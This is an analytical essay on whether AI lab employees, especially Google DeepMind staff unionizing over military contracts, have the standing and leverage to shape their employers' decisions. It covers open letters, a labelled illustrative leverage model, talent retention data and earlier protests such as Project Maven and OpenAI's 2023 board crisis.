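Andrias writes that the people who understand AI most intimately are "increasingly alarmed" by what they are building. Most of the public evidence of this alarm comes from open letters, and the share of staff who signed depends heavily on which staff one counts. In April, 600-odd Google employees signed a letter against classified work. They were about 0.3% of Alphabet's workforce, which Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) puts at nearly 200,000, but many Alphabet employees have little to do with building AI. If all the signers had worked at DeepMind, which has roughly 10,000 people, they would have been about 6% of the lab.

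A letter published on 28 July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", allows a better estimate. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, published a count by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn:

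| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| All three | 4% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

Deseret News (2026) reported that the number of signers later rose to 1,376 and that at least a quarter were anonymous. This suggests that some feared the consequences and that others may have decided not to sign.

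The count may also overstate the conflict between staff and employers. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Fortune (2026) names Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signers. Signing a letter that one's chief executive has signed takes less courage than signing a protest against him. The letter asked only for the means to slow AI down, although Deseret News described it as a request for a slowdown. One OpenAI signer wrote "I'm not in favor of stopping", while another thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban on AI development.

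The signers also had a different worry from the DeepMind campaigners. They feared that AI might develop faster than anyone could understand or control, and the letter doesn't mention armies. Andrias groups together fears about weapons, jobs and privacy, but someone who has one of these fears may not share the others, or be willing to strike over them. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Jasmine Sun, a journalist who covers the industry from San Francisco, described a divided workforce whose motives include real optimism about what AI will do for humanity.

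Only a minority of lab staff have publicly voiced alarm about AI, though that minority is probably growing. In 2024, 13 current and former employees signed a public letter about AI's risks, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Two years later, more than a thousand current employees signed one, although its demands on their employers were weaker. An anonymous poll of all lab staff would be better evidence than either letter.

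A minority of workers is enough for the half of Andrias's argument that concerns warning the public. A warning from 4% of a company's engineers is worth hearing if they know something relevant. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns AI could kill everyone, made this point in response to the July letter, saying that the authorities would close a bridge at once if experts disagreed this much about its safety. A minority has less bargaining power, however, because a company can manage without 4% of its engineers much more easily than without half of them.

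Workers may not need a union to warn the public. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a junior Anthropic employee, accused two leading labs of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) counted 142 million views on X for the warning and reported that it had led many members of Congress to call for regulation. Coxon got the public's attention on his own, so if a union adds something, it would have to be the ability to make a company act.

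### Whether lab staff speak for the public

Nobody elected AI engineers, and they differ from most people in ways that affect their judgment. They are paid well, often partly in shares. *Control and Alternatives*, an essay on the tech industry, argues that employers give workers shares gradually over four years, and talk of changing the world, to align workers' identities with the employers' interests. An engineer with unvested shares loses money by quitting, but also loses money if the company turns down enough profitable work to lower its value.

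Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said in an article reposted by CuencaHighLife that tech workers are pursuing lucrative AI jobs despite ethical doubts because people feel there won't be many opportunities to make money in the future. If he is right, the fear of automation that might lead staff to organize also gives them a reason to keep quiet and collect their pay.

The conflict of interest is probably worst over jobs. Lab staff get richer if their models succeed in replacing office workers, although they could later lose their own jobs to the models. The public therefore has little reason to expect them to bargain on its behalf on this issue. Military contracts are different, because staff who object to them gain no money if they win and may lose some.

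That difference suggests a good reply on Andrias's behalf. High pay gives staff a reason to stay silent about risks, not to invent them, so their shares make an objection more credible when it could cost them money. For the same reason, their silence is poor evidence that all is well. The reply doesn't work for every warning. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that, after the July letter, a former Microsoft executive wrote of the labs' leaders, "They could just stop". A chief executive loses much less by asking a government to act than by giving up a contract.

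Andrias's argument also doesn't require staff to represent the public perfectly. Executives and investors now make the decisions, and they own more shares than staff do and, in her view, understand the systems less well. Including engineers would bring in people with better information and somewhat different interests. But this supports giving staff a say in decisions more than giving them control. A union answers to its members, and nothing in her proposal would make it consider the public when its members and the public disagree.

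### Where Andrias and Lovely differ

Lovely and Andrias agree that AI engineers are scarce, that companies won't reliably restrain themselves, and that staff should organize. But Andrias cites the Project Maven protest as evidence that collective action works, while Lovely counts it among the tactics that no longer work.

Andrias and Lovely also have different goals. Andrias hopes for AI under democratic control, with workers among those who govern it, while Lovely wants to end the effort to replace human labor. When the July letter came out, he wrote in *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* that it was a welcome step but didn't go far enough.

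The disagreement over time matters most in practice. Andrias's other historical model is the autoworkers' union. Over decades, it helped turn low-wage jobs into the backbone of the middle class, and its leaders later supported the civil rights movement. If engineers stay hard to replace, AI workers have time to build unions slowly, win better labor laws and extend their agreements from one company to the next. If Lovely is right that their leverage will disappear once AI can do their research, a union that spends three years in court over recognition may not win the right to bargain until its members are losing that leverage.

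## The case against giving staff control over AI contracts

Lovely and Andrias want lab staff to influence what their employers sell. Google's managers and other opponents of the DeepMind campaign think staff should have much less say than the campaigners want.

The strength of the case against staff control depends on which power staff would get. An individual right to refuse lets an engineer decline to work on a project while the company carries on with it. A consultative ethics body reviews contracts and gives advice that management can reject. A collective veto lets staff block a contract.

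The DeepMind campaigners are asking for a right to refuse and an ethics body whose powers they haven't specified, but not for a formal veto. But Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarizes a WIRED report, says that if staff win recognition, they intend to demand that Google back out of its US and Israeli military contracts. Google could reject the demand and risk a strike. If the strike forced Google to give way, the union would have a veto in practice.

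### Google's preference for direct dialogue

After the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee on 12 November, a DeepMind spokesperson said the company had "consistently listened to both those seeking to unionize and those opposed". Google also told WIRED that employees had "a variety of other channels and opportunities to discuss their views" on topics outside the recognition process. On this view, staff can discuss military contracts with management but not bargain over them.

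The spokesperson didn't say how many employees oppose the union, or why. One reason might be that the unions would bargain for them too. That matters more for contracts with Israel or the Pentagon, which colleagues may sincerely disagree about, than for pay, which nearly everyone wants more of. The unions could win with the votes of a minority of the unit and then speak for everyone in it.

This worry may be the best version of the managers' reported claim that unions are undemocratic. Steinhorn thinks the claim failed to persuade because unions exist to negotiate for many people at once, but a dissenting engineer might dislike exactly that. Direct dialogue lets the dissenter speak for herself, though it gives nobody a vote. A right to refuse also avoids the problem, because an engineer who uses it doesn't commit anyone else.

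Dialogue is only useful if staff know what there is to discuss. Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reports that Google did not tell employees when it signed the Pentagon deal, and they found out from news stories shared in group chats. Sofia Liguori, the engineer who later resigned, said management mainly responded to workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust leaders to sign good contracts, according to The Next Web. The CWU's John Chadfield complained that management treated the later talks with the unions as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". These are one side's accounts, but if they are accurate, Google's dialogue fell well short of consultation.

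### Google's defense of national security work

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the company's military work in a memo quoted in *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026): "We have proudly worked with defense departments since Google's earliest days." A Google spokesperson said in April that the company still supported a consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

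Those limits sound close to what many staff want. The dispute is over whether they bind the Pentagon. According to Transformer, under the contract Google's models "should not be used for" those purposes, but the company has no "right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, pointed out that "should not" creates no enforceable obligation. He added that the contract appears to require Google to remove technical safeguards if they stop the Pentagon from doing something lawful.

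Hassabis has given the fullest explanation of why Google changed its policy in 2025. "Western democratic values are under threat," he told Axios that February, and he said the company was "duty bound" to help where it was uniquely suited. Two months later he gave Perrigo the same reason and added that government work makes it easier to work with regulated industries such as banking and health care. In January 2026 he told a staff meeting that it was "incumbent on us to work with democratically elected governments", Claw Times reported, citing Business Insider.

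Hassabis also told Perrigo that "nothing's changed about our principles", which is partly true. *Responsible AI*, Google's announcement of the new policy, keeps the old test of whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks, but drops the list of things the company would not do whatever the benefits. Executives now weigh each contract themselves, and an outsider would struggle to show that they had broken a rule.

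The threat to democracy is a reason to sell AI to democratic governments, but it doesn't determine the terms of sale. Someone who shares Hassabis's fear could still want Google to insist on a binding ban on mass surveillance of a democracy's own citizens, perhaps even because of that fear.

### Who should decide what an army may use

The democratic objection to a staff veto is that defense policy belongs to elected governments. Voters choose a government, which commands the armed forces under laws that a legislature can change and courts can enforce. If engineers decide which lawful operations an army may use AI for, they hold a power that voters did not give them and cannot take away. The DeepMind campaign is especially open to this objection because its members work in Britain and one of the armies involved is American.

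Someone can object to staff control and still agree with the staff about Gaza and the Pentagon. Supporters of staff control can test their view by imagining that engineers with the opposite politics had stopped a lab from selling air-defense software to Ukraine.

But declining to supply a government is different from overruling it. If Google turned the Pentagon down, the US government would keep all its legal powers and could buy from another company, build its own system or ask Congress for a law compelling companies to help. Executives are unelected too, and they turn customers away. If democratic authority ruled out a staff veto because staff are unelected, it would also rule out Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms and Google's 2018 pledge. The US government comes close to accepting that conclusion. Claw Times reports that after Anthropic's refusal, the Justice Department called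 the company an "unacceptable national security risk" in a court brief.

The objection also assumes that the law reflects what voters or their representatives have decided. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, gives a reason to doubt this for surveillance. The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 and the USA Freedom Act of 2015 all seem to prohibit mass surveillance of Americans, but legal experts made the same point to her about commercially bought data as Amodei made to Anthropic's staff. The apparent exception for such data looks more like a gap in old laws than a choice by Congress.

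In their April letter to Google's chief executive, staff gave a different reply, writing that their closeness to AI "creates a responsibility to highlight and prevent" its most dangerous uses (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter*, 2026). To highlight a danger, staff need only a way to warn people, and their warnings help voters and legislators make better decisions. The democratic objection is strong when staff seek to prevent a use, because that requires something like a veto. Engineers know better than most people what a model can do and how it fails, but they have no special knowledge of when a country should use force.

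The objection is weak when applied to an individual right to refuse. Even democracies that conscript soldiers usually make some allowance for conscientious objectors, and an engineer in London has much less of a duty to serve the Pentagon than a conscript has to serve his own country.

### Rivals and adversaries

A veto would restrain only the labs whose staff have scruples and are free to act on them. Engineers in an authoritarian country could not block their army's contracts, so that country might gain on democracies whose engineers could. A ban won by a union would cover one company in one country, but Hassabis said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) that rules to control AI work only when most nations agree to them.

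A refusal would harm national security less if the military could get the same thing elsewhere. Google's 2025 policy distinguishes between widely available general-purpose technology and "bespoke" research for a particular customer. Bespoke work, such as Hassabis's examples of cyber defense and biosecurity, would be much harder to replace. Opponents of staff control can't consistently argue that refusing a particular contract would leave the country exposed and that a rival would supply the same thing anyway.

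The staff's broadest demands are vulnerable to this argument. According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, staff told Google in the April letter that the only way to be sure of avoiding association with harm was to "reject any classified workloads". That would rule out classified work on defending hospitals from cyberattack as well as on choosing targets. Miller notes that the letter proposed no other way for Google to work with the military. Restoring the 2018 pledge would do less damage because it was narrower and left room for defensive work.

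Opponents also fear that when a careful company withdraws, a less scrupulous one will take its place. Something similar happened in 2026, with Google among the replacements. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI and xAI accepted them, and Google followed with a contract that legal experts told Nolan appeared to be the most permissive yet. Bullock told her that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the government wouldn't use its models for certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, and that Google's did not. He cautioned that OpenAI had published less of its contract, so the comparison could change. But if a company defends a contract by saying a replacement would be worse, it needs better terms than the replacement would accept, and on this evidence Google doesn't have them.

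One DeepMind researcher who objects to the deal told Nolan that models like Gemini are still too slow and too large to run on a device like a drone. He was more worried that the contract would set a precedent for later, more capable systems. If he is right about those limits, withholding Gemini today would give an adversary little advantage in autonomous weapons, though withholding it might still matter for intelligence analysis or planning.

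A veto limited to Britain might do little to restrict the Pentagon's access to Google's AI. The proposed bargaining unit covers roughly a tenth of DeepMind's workforce, and Google could try to move the disputed work to California. Britain would then bear much of the loss.

### The risk to investment in Britain

James Rogan, a former US diplomat who later worked in law and finance, made the economic case against the union in *The UK cannot allow unions to ruin its AI revolution* (Washington Examiner, 8 May 2026). He argues that unions with too much economic power reduce private investment and slow growth. He thinks DeepMind succeeded because it could attract elite researchers and let them work without the rigid bureaucracy that has held back other British industries. If its staff became militant, he says, investors would put their money into the United States, where the labor market is more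 flexible.

Rogan gives no figures on unions and investment, but a standard economic argument supports his claim. Once a company has spent money on something it can't easily move, such as a factory, a union can demand a larger share of the returns. A company that foresees this will invest less. The risk is smaller for an AI lab in London than for a car factory, because the lab's main assets, its researchers and software, are easier to move abroad. But this also means Google could respond to a union it disliked by hiring elsewhere.

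WIRED's *Google DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Over Military AI Deals* reported in May that Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced large expansions in London since the start of the year. The announcements show that London was attractive to AI labs, but they came before the DeepMind letter, so they can't show how investors would react to a powerful union. The CWU hopes the DeepMind campaign will encourage staff at both companies to organize. If they did, investors could no longer avoid a union by choosing a different lab in London.

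Overriding staff can also harm the company. In August some company sources told Axios that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late partly because of low morale. Fortune (2026) reported that insiders wondered whether Google had lost its way, and listed the public fight over defense contracts among the reasons, along with delayed models and the loss of prominent researchers. Neither report separates the effect of the contracts from DeepMind's other troubles, and Rogan could answer that the staff started the fight.

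Investors would probably worry most about a staff veto over customers, because it could close off a whole market at short notice. Giving individual employees the right to opt out of a contract would cost investors much less. The prospect of more investment in London is also a poor reason for employees to keep working on a contract they believe helps kill civilians.

### The difficulty of drafting a right to refuse

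These objections are weakest against the individual right to refuse, but that right would be hard to apply because Gemini is a general-purpose model, so almost anyone who improves it also improves what the Pentagon can use. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that "the things I've pushed to improve might be used in very different ways". The union and Google would have to agree on how close to a military use an engineer's work must be before she can decline it.

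If the right to refuse work covered only projects built for a military customer, Google could fairly easily assign someone else. But that right would do little for staff who object to the Pentagon deal because the military can use the ordinary Gemini models. It wouldn't have helped Liguori either, since she joined DeepMind to work on electricity grids. If the right covered any contribution to Gemini, a large part of the lab could stop its main work and stay on the payroll, which Google would see as little different from a strike.

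A consultative body avoids this problem because it reviews contracts, not individual engineers' tasks. Many of the complaints about the Pentagon deal concern its wording, so reviewers may not need to see any classified work. That could answer an objection Google might raise, that outsiders and staff without security clearance can't oversee classified work. Hassabis told Axios that Google already had "the right committees" to judge such questions, so the company accepts the need for review. The staff want some reviewers to be independent of management. If independent reviewers had seen the draft contract, they could have warned that "should not" was unenforceable, although Google could still have signed it.

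## What it costs a lab to lose or replace its staff

If the DeepMind staff can't persuade management to accept their demands, they have to make refusing worse for the lab than agreeing. Lovely and Andrias think the staff can do this because AI engineers are scarce, but scarcity is only one of the things that determine how much a threat could hurt the lab.

### A simple model of leverage

A short formula separates the parts. It is only an illustration, and the figures in it are invented. The expected cost to a lab of a threat from its staff is

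p × s × V × T

where p is the chance that the staff act, s is the share of their work that nobody else can cover, V is the value of a week's work, and T is the number of weeks the disruption lasts. If the lab cares only about money, it concedes when this cost exceeds the cost of conceding.

Suppose a week's work is worth $100 million and the concession would cost $200 million.

| | Weak threat | Strong threat |
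|---|---|---|
| Chance that staff act (p) | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Share of work nobody can cover (s) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Value of a week's work (V) | $100 million | $100 million |
| Weeks of disruption (T) | 4 | 6 |
| Expected cost to the lab | $24 million | $240 million |

The lab would resist the weak threat and give in to the strong one. The strong threat would cost it ten times as much, although each of its terms is less than three times as large, because the terms multiply. For the same reason, a threat gives workers little leverage if any term is close to zero, as when a united workforce is easy to replace or an irreplaceable engineer would never walk out.

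Managers have to act on their own estimate of p, the chance of the strong strike, and that estimate may be wrong. If they put it at 0.3, they would expect the strike to cost $90 million and would refuse to concede. If the staff then walked out, the expected cost would rise to $300 million and the managers would wish they had settled. The coming ballot will improve their estimate only slightly, because voting for a union takes much less commitment than striking.

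### What giving way would cost Google

In a ZNetwork article, a DeepMind employee called the military contracts "far from an economic necessity" and valued Project Nimbus at $1.2 billion. Alphabet took in $109.9 billion in one quarter, according to TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* (2026). The entire Nimbus contract, which Google shares with Amazon, is therefore worth about one day of Alphabet's revenue.

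The employee is right about revenue, but the contract may be the smaller part of what Google could lose. Nolan reported that the Pentagon's order against Anthropic gave the military and its contractors six months to stop using the company's products. Many defense contractors presumably use Google's cloud services, so a similar order against Google could cost it far more than the contract. Managers may also fear that one concession would encourage staff to demand another.

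On the invented figures, the weak threat would be enough to win any concession that cost less than $24 million, perhaps including a narrow right to refuse military projects. Even the strong threat might not end the Pentagon deal. The staff's leverage therefore depends a good deal on what they demand.

### London's share of the work

The example's $100 million a week is only about 1% of Alphabet's weekly revenue. Divided among DeepMind's roughly 10,000 people, it comes to $10,000 each, a reasonable estimate for well-paid engineers. But the unions want to represent only 1,200 of them. At the same rate, a week of their work is worth $12 million, and the strong threat falls from $240 million to about $29 million.

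An average like this could badly understate London's importance. If only a London team understood its part of Gemini, the team's absence could delay a release for the whole company. The proposed unit covers staff in "product-focused roles", according to Bot Mutiny, so many of them may work on Gemini or close to it. But about a dozen other offices could take over some of that work. Google doesn't publish how it divides the work, so outsiders can't tell whether London is a bottleneck or one large office among several.

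### What labs pay for a few stars

The most striking evidence of scarcity comes from a few people, including Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most large language models. He left Google in 2021 and co-founded the startup Character.AI. About three years later, Google paid roughly $2.7 billion in a licensing deal that brought him back. He made hundreds of millions of dollars from the deal, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌为何突然流失多位AI人才？* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting. About 20 months after returning, he left for OpenAI.

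Google was partly buying judgment. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) explains that the most sought-after researchers know which ideas are worth pursuing and how to run enormous experiments, and that they attract other good scientists. A lab can't get these things from published papers or code. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, has said that money and resources are not a problem and that keeping his team together may be his biggest risk, according to *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂* (万, 2026). DeepSeek still finished V4, although the same article reports that the V4 technical report marks ten core researchers, out of nearly 300 authors, as having left.

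Investors also seem to care about star researchers. Two days after Shazeer announced his departure in June 2026, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, said he was leaving for Anthropic. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 7% at one point on 22 June, and 新浪网's *谷歌一夜蒸发15000亿，只因失去了两个人* (2026) attributes the fall to the two exits. Alphabet was worth over $4 trillion, so the fall erased more than $200 billion, which is more than anyone's research is worth. If the exits did cause the fall, investors probably took them as a sign that Google was losing the AI race. A public walkout by well-known researchers might alarm managers for the same reason, even if colleagues could cover the work.

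But star researchers have mostly used their market value to leave. Google pays its staff largely in its own shares, which are unlikely to multiply in value quickly. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI were still private and could offer shares that might rise faster. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), current and former DeepMind staff also attributed departures to cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, and frustration over Google's place in the AI race. They did not list military contracts as a reason.

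Losing star employees has already cost Google a lot, and they left for reasons that a union agreement on ethics wouldn't address. Someone who can make a fortune elsewhere also needs a union less than the colleagues who stay.

### How many ordinary engineers leave

Most people in the London unit are not Shazeer or Jumper. The better evidence about them comes from data on thousands of engineers.

In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire published *The SignalFire State of Tech Talent Report*, based on a platform that tracks more than 650 million professionals. According to Fortune's (2025) summary, Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, DeepMind 78% and OpenAI 67%. DeepMind did well, but it had still lost more than a fifth of its recent hires, so it must have been used to replacing people.

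A newer study by Zeki Data, a British firm, is less favorable to DeepMind. It used public information from August 2026 to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. It found that DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2022–23 DeepMind accounted for 49% of such hiring in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but by 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%. Staff in London who want to leave now have more local employers to choose from.

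The exact ratios may be unreliable. For 2025, Zeki counted 22 arrivals at Anthropic for each departure, while OODA Loop reported a SignalFire figure of 2.68 from about the same time. The two firms must have counted different people or used very different methods. Zeki's finding that DeepMind's position has worsened is more reliable than its exact figures, because it compares DeepMind with its own earlier figures.

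Nolan also reports that DeepMind suffered "a net loss" of experts in language models and related systems, because they made up 19.2% of leavers over the past year and only 15.6% of joiners. Those percentages don't show that the number of experts fell. If two people join for every one who leaves, 100 leavers would include about 19 of these experts, and the 200 joiners about 31. DeepMind could have more of these experts than before, though it may have replaced experienced ones with newcomers.

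Anthropic was the most common destination for people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, taking 25% of them. The moves to Anthropic, which refused the Pentagon's terms, don't show that Google's contracts drove people out. SignalFire had found almost 11 engineers moving from DeepMind to Anthropic for each one going the other way in 2025, before the Pentagon dispute. Of the more recent leavers, 14% went to OpenAI, which had signed its own Pentagon deal.

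Ethics may still have some effect on where researchers work. Axios reports that top researchers consider, among other things, whether a lab's leaders will use their power responsibly. Anthropic had the best retention rate in SignalFire's data even though Amodei refused to match Meta's highest pay offers, so its staff probably stay for more than money. If DeepMind's employees care about the same things, Google's military work could make hiring and retention somewhat harder even if few people resign in protest.

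Few people have quit DeepMind over military ties. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported in 2025 that five employees had. About 300 London staff were then trying to join the CWU. If all of them joined and stayed, they would make up a quarter of the proposed bargaining unit.

### How long a replacement takes

None of these studies measures how long a lab takes to replace a specialist. Steinhorn, who interviewed only union supporters, reports that attrition is a major concern for DeepMind's human resources team. She also writes that training new staff may be nearly impossible, because one model may replace another before a newcomer has learned the job. That claim can't be right as it stands, because DeepMind's research and engineering workforce has grown by about 27% a year since 2022, which requires training newcomers. They may still take months to become fully useful, and the experienced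 staff who teach them have less time for their own work.

Employment contracts can add to the delay. Former DeepMind employees in Britain have described non-compete clauses, which bar people from working for a rival for a fixed period after they leave. The period is often six months for engineers on projects like Gemini and a year for some senior researchers, according to TechSpot's *Google's DeepMind accused of paying AI staff to do nothing*. Some spend that time on "garden leave", when they receive full pay but can't work elsewhere. Google replied that it uses the clauses "selectively" and that its contracts match market standards.

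These noncompete clauses weaken the threat to resign. DeepMind loses the engineer's work at once, but a competitor can't use what the engineer knows until months later, when some of it will be out of date. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports complaints that the rules hold staff back in a fast-moving field. An engineer might put up with a contract she dislikes to avoid a year away from AI research.

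The same terms could slow Google's own hiring. If its contracts match the market, an engineer at another London lab might be unable to start at Google for six months. Google could avoid this delay by promoting its own staff, moving people from other offices, or hiring in California, where most non-competes are void.

Even a six-month gap wouldn't cost Google much if only ordinary engineers left. Suppose 60 people, or 5% of the London unit, resigned and nobody could do any of their work for 26 weeks. At $10,000 per person per week, Google would lose about $16 million, less than the expected cost of the weak threat. It would lose much more if a whole project depended on some of those 60 people. Otherwise, resignations hurt the people who resign more than they hurt Google, which is a good reason for objectors to stay and organize.

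### The view that the leverage has already gone

Some current and former Google employees think their power has already shrunk too far for the old methods to work. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Project Maven, told a reporter that layoffs have made organizing harder. She said companies want to spend money on AI instead of staff, and think AI may even replace engineers. She also said Google made it harder for staff to find each other after Maven by shutting down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network.

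In the model, the loss of mailing lists and the fear of layoffs both lower p, because staff are less likely to act together if they can't talk to each other or are worried about their jobs. Neither makes the work easier to cover. A current DeepMind researcher gave an example of the communication problem, saying that some colleagues didn't know about the Pentagon deal or the letter against it. The researcher wanted to use "the little leverage that exists" to get more transparency, a more modest aim than ending the contract.

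On 16 July 2026, more than 100 Google workers rallied outside the company's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and union leaders delivered a petition for layoff protections with 4,500 signatures to chief executive Sundar Pichai and three other top executives, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). The Alphabet Workers Union began the campaign after Google laid off 12,000 people in January 2023.

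The signers wanted guaranteed severance pay and voluntary exit packages before any compulsory layoffs. They also asked for the option of taking severance as extended paid leave, which would help people keep their health coverage and immigration status, according to KQED's *4,500 Google Employees Demand Job Security Amid Big Tech Layoffs* (2026). Their other main demand was to end a performance review system that they said grades staff on a curve. Google denies that it forces ratings into a fixed distribution.

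The job security petition had 4,500 signatures, more than four times the roughly 1,000 on the letter against the Pentagon deal. The issue evidently motivates many employees who won't sign a letter about military work. But the signatories were only about 2.4% of Google's workforce of more than 190,000. Most of their demands concern the terms on which people leave rather than Google's power to make them leave, which suggests they expect more layoffs.

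TechSpot reports the union's claim that Google has offered voluntary exit packages to more than 70,000 workers since the campaign began. The campaign may have won these offers, but they are weak evidence of leverage because a company that wants a smaller workforce has its own reasons to offer buyouts. They still fit the model, in which a company readily gives staff what costs it little.

The erosion view describes Google as a whole better than it describes DeepMind. Alphabet has laid off more than 14,000 people since the start of 2023, but DeepMind has had no layoffs in years, according to Steinhorn. Layoffs elsewhere in Google don't show that managers could do without the people who train Gemini.

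The DeepMind employee who wrote for ZNetwork said the union would seek assurances about redundancies caused by automation, alongside its ethical demands. Tech Newsday's *Google DeepMind staff in London push to unionize over military AI concerns* also mentions safeguards against such layoffs. Adding job security to the campaign could bring in colleagues who are indifferent to military contracts. But Google might then offer redundancy terms and keep the contracts.

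### What a research strike could do

In May, Computer Weekly described research strikes in which staff would hold back significant improvements, such as a better way to train Gemini, but carry on with minor tasks.

A research strike is much narrower than the strike Sofia Liguori had in mind when she told Steinhorn that AI systems "need continuous maintenance" and that the labs can't withstand strikes. If engineers stopped all maintenance, users might notice failures within days, whereas during a research strike Gemini would keep running and customers would keep paying. Liguori added that she wasn't saying the staff were close to any strike.

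A research strike would take time to do damage. Improvements to a model often build on one another, so a missing result can hold up several more. A training method that isn't ready when a large training run begins may have to wait for the next model, so a research delay of a few weeks could put Gemini behind its rivals for months. Google might care a great deal about falling behind, but the strike would have to last long enough for managers to believe that would happen.

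Secrecy would help strikers hold out. Those who concealed the strike by still making small updates, as in the plan Lovely quotes, would presumably still be paid, so they could keep going for months, whereas people who walk out lose pay from the first day.

But managers who don't know about a strike put p at zero, so they have no reason to concede. Announcing it afterwards might not help much, because research is unpredictable and the union would struggle to prove that the strike had caused a delay.

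Strikers would also find it hard to check whether their colleagues were taking part. An engineer who had promised to hold back a good idea could publish it, get the credit and tell the others that she was still on strike. One who kept the promise could get a poor performance rating, since her manager would see only that her work had slowed.

A strike would have less leverage if few staff joined. Suppose 300 London staff took part, the number who were trying to join the union in 2025. If each person's work were worth $10,000 a week and half of it could not be covered, the strike would cost Google $1.5 million a week. That would come to $39 million after six months, far short of the $200 million in the example. Colleagues abroad could also do much of the work unless they were striking too, so a campaign across several countries would be much more powerful than one in London alone.

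Nolan notes that relatively few people have the experience to train and improve frontier models. If 30 of them took part, they might delay Gemini more than 300 engineers spread across other projects would. But Google would soon work out who they were, and could offer them more money or better jobs.

A better plan might be to announce that named teams would not work on the next Gemini training run until Google met a specific demand. Managers could then estimate the cost and would know how to avoid it. The strikers would lose the anonymity that the organizers have valued, so they would need to be sure the law protected them.

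## What earlier staff protests at AI companies achieved

No staff at a frontier lab are publicly known to have tried a research strike, so the evidence on whether pressure works comes from petitions, sit-ins, resignations and threats to resign. Most of it concerns Google, but the most dramatic case was at OpenAI, and that protest was not about how AI was used.

### Project Maven in 2018

Under Project Maven, Google helped the Pentagon analyze drone footage. Roughly 4,000 employees signed the petition against it, according to IBTimes UK, or about 5% of Alphabet's workforce at the time. They wanted Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build warfare technology. About a dozen people resigned. In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out the following year, and a week later it published the principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

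The staff got most of what they asked for, but Google had little to lose by giving way. It told employees the contract was worth about $9 million, although leaked emails showed that some managers hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year. Google only had to let the contract expire, and the Pentagon had not threatened to punish companies that turned it down. Some of Google's leaders may also have agreed with the protesters. In a 2025 interview quoted in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who worked at Google during the protests, said he knew that its co-founder Sergey Brin disliked military uses of AI.

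Later in 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. The same essay attributes the withdrawal to the new principles. Google did cite them, but it also said it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so it may have expected to lose anyway.

Palantir took over the Maven work, so the protest did not end it. But in March 2026 the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven eight years earlier.

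### OpenAI in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. By Monday most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, who had quit in protest. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a director had voted to dismiss Altman. OpenAI announced Altman's return within five days of his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

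No other staff at a leading AI company have won so much so quickly. The threat to quit was believable because Microsoft had publicly offered jobs to everyone who wanted to leave. Engineers who signed didn't risk unemployment, and they could see from the rising number of signatures that their colleagues were joining them.

The staff also had powerful allies. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and wanted Altman back, as did other investors. Employees were expecting to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. They were also supporting their chief executive, whereas DeepMind's campaigners are opposing theirs. The case shows that a nearly united workforce can defeat a board when executives and investors support it and workers have a financial interest in the same result, but not that it could have defeated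 the executives and investors too.

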